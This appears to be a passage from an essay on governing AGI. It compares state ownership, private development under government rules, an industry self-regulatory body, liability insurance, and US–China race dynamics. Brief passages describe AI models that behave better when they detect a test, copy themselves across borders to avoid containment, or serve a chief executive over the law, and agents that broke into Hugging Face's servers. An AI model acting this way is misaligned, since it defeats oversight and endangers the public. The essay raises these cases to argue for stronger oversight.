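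The Trump administration has considered a smaller stake, and senior officials reportedly held preliminary talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares or sharing profits. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes all of these plans. He argues that officials would choose winners, companies would compete for political favour, and the United States would lose the private experimentation that put it ahead. The administration has already used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

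Thierer's most persuasive argument is that government ownership of AI models could threaten speech, because millions of people get information from them and the government could influence the answers. A federal judge has already ruled that the Pentagon illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views, so this danger isn't hypothetical. His argument about innovation is a weaker objection to safety controls, because faster progress can also bring dangers sooner.

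The Berkman Klein Center's *Bernie Sanders’ AI sovereign wealth fund plan is good* (2026) describes a different kind of public ownership, proposed by Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, in which public institutions would build and run their own models alongside private ones. This wouldn't stop a careless company, but the government would gain staff who understand the technology from experience.

### Private companies under government rules

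In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more private companies develop AGI and that people all over the world be able to buy shares in them. Governments, pension funds and charities could invest too. The companies would follow safety rules set by the country where they are based. That country's government could block dangerous products or halt development, but would promise not to nationalise the companies or force foreigners to sell their shares.

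Bostrom argues that property law is older and better tested than any institution people might invent for AGI. Foreign governments that own shares in an American company would also have less reason to resent it or race against it. He suggests letting even a rival country buy up to about 20% of the shares. This arrangement would be easier to adopt than an international project because it is close to the present one.

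Bostrom also argues that his proposed company would be fairer than an American state project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to almost 1, where one person has everything. Bostrom estimates it at 0.90–0.92 for global share ownership. If every American had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96, because Americans are 4.2% of the world's people. However, an American with no savings would have a vote in the national project but a say in the company only through a government or fund that owned shares.

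Wide ownership also doesn't guarantee wide control. Bostrom gives an illustrative example with three classes of shares, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If founders held 1% of all shares, all in the highest class, and everyone else held the lowest class, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom says votes should ideally be spread widely too. However, founders have little reason to give up their votes.

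The most serious weakness is that the promises might be broken in a crisis. Western governments froze Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, and China might expect the same to happen to its AGI shares. Bostrom suggests treaties and data centres in several countries to make seizure harder, but any protection against unjust seizure of a company could also block a necessary one.

The other half of this arrangement is the rules themselves, which Bostrom mostly leaves to governments. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release. By 4 December Congress had three serious proposals, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

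| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | A licence before any advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and power to limit how fast models improve |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the oversight that worked at Peach Bottom, because it would put inspectors on site and let an agency shut down dangerous work. It would also apply to models that a company uses only internally, which release rules don't cover. But apart from emergency halt orders, most of it would take effect only after 18 months. None of the three proposals had become law, so companies still faced the improvised federal controls that had produced the Fable order.

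### A self-regulatory organisation

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed that the AI version of the body use regularly updated tests to decide which models counted as "frontier". At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. The body would eventually write its own secret tests, so that companies couldn't train models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown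 if the danger became serious enough.

The case for this plan is that an industry body could pay enough to attract experts and change its tests faster than a government agency could. A slowdown that covered every leading company would also cost each of them less than stopping alone. But Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, two of whom had advised federal agencies on AI, identified five problems that its designers would have to solve (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*):

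- **Independence.** Companies would pay the body that judged them. Banks paid credit-rating agencies in the same way before the 2008 financial crisis, and the agencies lost the public's trust.
- **Secrecy.** Some test results would be useful to an attacker, so the body would become a major target for spies. Too much secrecy could turn it into an arm of the intelligence agencies, while too little attention to security could leave dangerous abilities untested.
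- **Legitimacy.** Other countries may not accept standards from an American industry body, and the public may not trust one that ignores jobs and privacy.
- **Access.** Companies now decide which models outsiders can test and on what terms. They also employ many of the people who know how to test them.
- **Measurement.** Nobody has a settled way to measure the danger of a frontier model, and a certificate can go out of date when the model changes.

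Nguyen and colleagues want funders outside the industry to pay for writing the safety standards, and companies to pay for shared testing equipment. This would help, but it wouldn't remove the companies' influence over a body with so few members. FINRA has thousands of members, whereas if six AI companies shared the costs equally, any one of them could cut the budget by a sixth by leaving.

Hassabis wanted federal supervision, and the White House considered it. The SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such bodies, according to Fortune (2026), but it has no particular expertise in AI. The plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of a report by The Information. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among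 themselves first.

In September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI that would open by early 2027 without government oversight. It would set standards for testing, incident reports and auditors, but its enforcement powers were still unclear (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Without a regulator behind it, the authority would resemble the chemical industry's Responsible Care program more than FINRA or the nuclear industry's inspection body.

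An insurer could supply some of the missing pressure. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposed that AI companies jointly own an insurer that enforces standards and reviews members' accidents. Each company would then lose money when another was careless, as reactor owners do. The insurer still couldn't pay for the worst disasters, so it would work better alongside a regulator than instead of one.

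### How closely AGI resembles earlier technologies

A lesson from reactors or aircraft applies to AGI only if the conditions behind it still hold. One condition is that the overseer understands the technology. Rickover's engineers could overrule General Electric because they knew reactors well, whereas the FAA depended on Boeing to explain the 737 MAX. AGI is currently more like the 737 MAX, because companies employ most of the leading experts. According to TBPN Digest, the economist Tyler Cowen argues against nationalisation on the related ground that private companies built the strongest models, even in China. A state project could hire those companies' staff, but it would then depend on the people whose judgement it was supposed to check.

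AI hazards can also be harder to see. A plane crash is obvious and Geiger counters can detect leaked radiation, but a dangerous AI model may go unnoticed inside a company. Unlike a reactor, it may behave better when it detects a test, so passing an inspection is weaker evidence of safety for AI. Protected reporting and resident inspectors probably matter more for AGI than they did for aircraft, because insiders may be the only people who see the early signs.

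Most accidents in the historical record stayed within one region. Even Fukushima left most of Japan habitable. A stolen or escaped AI model can copy itself to computers in many countries within hours. Pathogens are the closest comparison, since they also reproduce and cross borders, but an AI model might also act deliberately to avoid containment. Paying victims afterwards did some good at Texas City but would matter little after a global catastrophe.

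AI developers can learn a lot from small failures, much as airlines do. Millions of people use the same models, so common faults appear quickly, and the Hugging Face break-in exposed weaknesses before anyone died. But a mild failure may not resemble the worst one, and Hastings-Woodhouse argues that people might not get a second chance after losing control of an AI more powerful than themselves. Past success is also weak evidence of safety. Ten releases without a catastrophe would rule out, at 95% confidence, only a risk above about 26% per release, and even that assumes each new model is no more dangerous than the last.

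The speed of AI development makes all of this harder. A reactor can run for decades on much the same design, so inspectors have time to learn its faults, while AI companies replace their best models within months. In November 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported fears that AI might be able to train a stronger successor by itself as early as summer 2027. If research ran at twice its normal pace, the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act took effect would bring three years of progress.

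Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect society to have more time to adapt than this suggests. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI will transform society and may automate AI research, but argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They also see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. They therefore want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient to AI's harms.

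They are probably right about many of AI's economic effects, since a hospital or a bank can take years to change how it works. But some of the dangers don't depend on anyone adopting the technology. Hugging Face, for example, did not choose to let OpenAI's agents into its servers. Their advice to strengthen society's defences is useful in either case, because following it doesn't require predicting how fast AI will improve.

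### An operator stronger than its overseer

An AGI developer might be able to defeat the US government, which neither BP nor Boeing could have done, however badly it behaved. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, points out that the leading AI companies are now only a few months apart, but that this gap would matter much more if AI greatly accelerated research. If progress became ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal 30 months of progress at the old pace. The army and police might come to depend on one company's AI, and that AI might be loyal to the company's chief executive. Or the company could keep its best models to itself and use them to develop weapons.

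Cotra suggests two rules. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally and train models to obey the law rather than the company. An outside body would check both. The first rule would prevent a company from secretly getting far ahead, but it could also put a dangerous model on the market. A company that obeyed it would have to stop using any model too dangerous to sell, which might usefully slow research.

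A state with sole control of AGI could be even more dangerous. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that a government can monitor a company that becomes too powerful and take it over by force, but nobody inside the country could easily do the same to the government. During the Manhattan Project, only a few members of Congress knew it existed. Bostrom notes that even Vice President Harry Truman did not learn about it until President Roosevelt died.

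States have also needed people to carry out or cover up their abuses, and some of those people resisted. The East German skiing coach refused to take part, and the Sverdlovsk pathologists kept evidence. A leader whose AI could do the work of soldiers, scientists and secret police would need fewer people, so fewer would have the chance to object. Training AI to obey the law would help only if that leader couldn't change the law or secretly retrain the AI.

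Forethought's earlier paper leans against a single Western project. Its later paper sees advantages in a government-led one, but considers only what would be desirable if the first AGI project might turn into a world government. In that case, it prefers a temporary project run by several democracies, each with a fixed share of the votes, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. The choice therefore depends largely on how fast AI would improve after reaching AGI. If rivals could catch up within months, several competing companies would limit one another's power. If they couldn't, who controlled the first AGI would matter far more than how many companies had competed to build it.

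### Races between companies and between states

A government can slow a race between its own companies by making them all follow the same rules. No authority can impose rules on both the United States and China, so an arrangement that stops companies from racing may do nothing to slow a race between countries.

| Arrangement | Race between companies | Race between states |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised AGI project | Largely ends at home | Could get better or worse |
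| Half share in every large company | Eases if the government votes for caution at all of them | Changes little |
| Private development under government rules | Eases if the rules cover every company | Might ease if rivals own shares and trust the host country |
| Self-regulatory organisation | Eases among members | Changes little unless other countries adopt its standards |

In a race between states, a centralised project could increase the leader's lead and make it easier to slow down, but it could also prompt a rival to speed up. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead of China and needs six months to make a powerful model safe. It could stop for six months and still be three months ahead. But if an American project prompted China to start its own and cut the lead to four months, the same pause would leave the United States two months behind. Forethought expects that centralisation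 would probably make China speed up. It would also be hard to justify pausing a project that politicians had created to beat China.

Only an agreement between states could deal with this race directly. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Such an agreement would need inspections, which the Biological Weapons Convention lacked. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests building controls into AI chips so that countries could check how others were using them. Training a frontier model currently takes huge data centres, which are easier to find than an anthrax laboratory. This advantage would disappear if developers learned to train dangerous models with far fewer chips.
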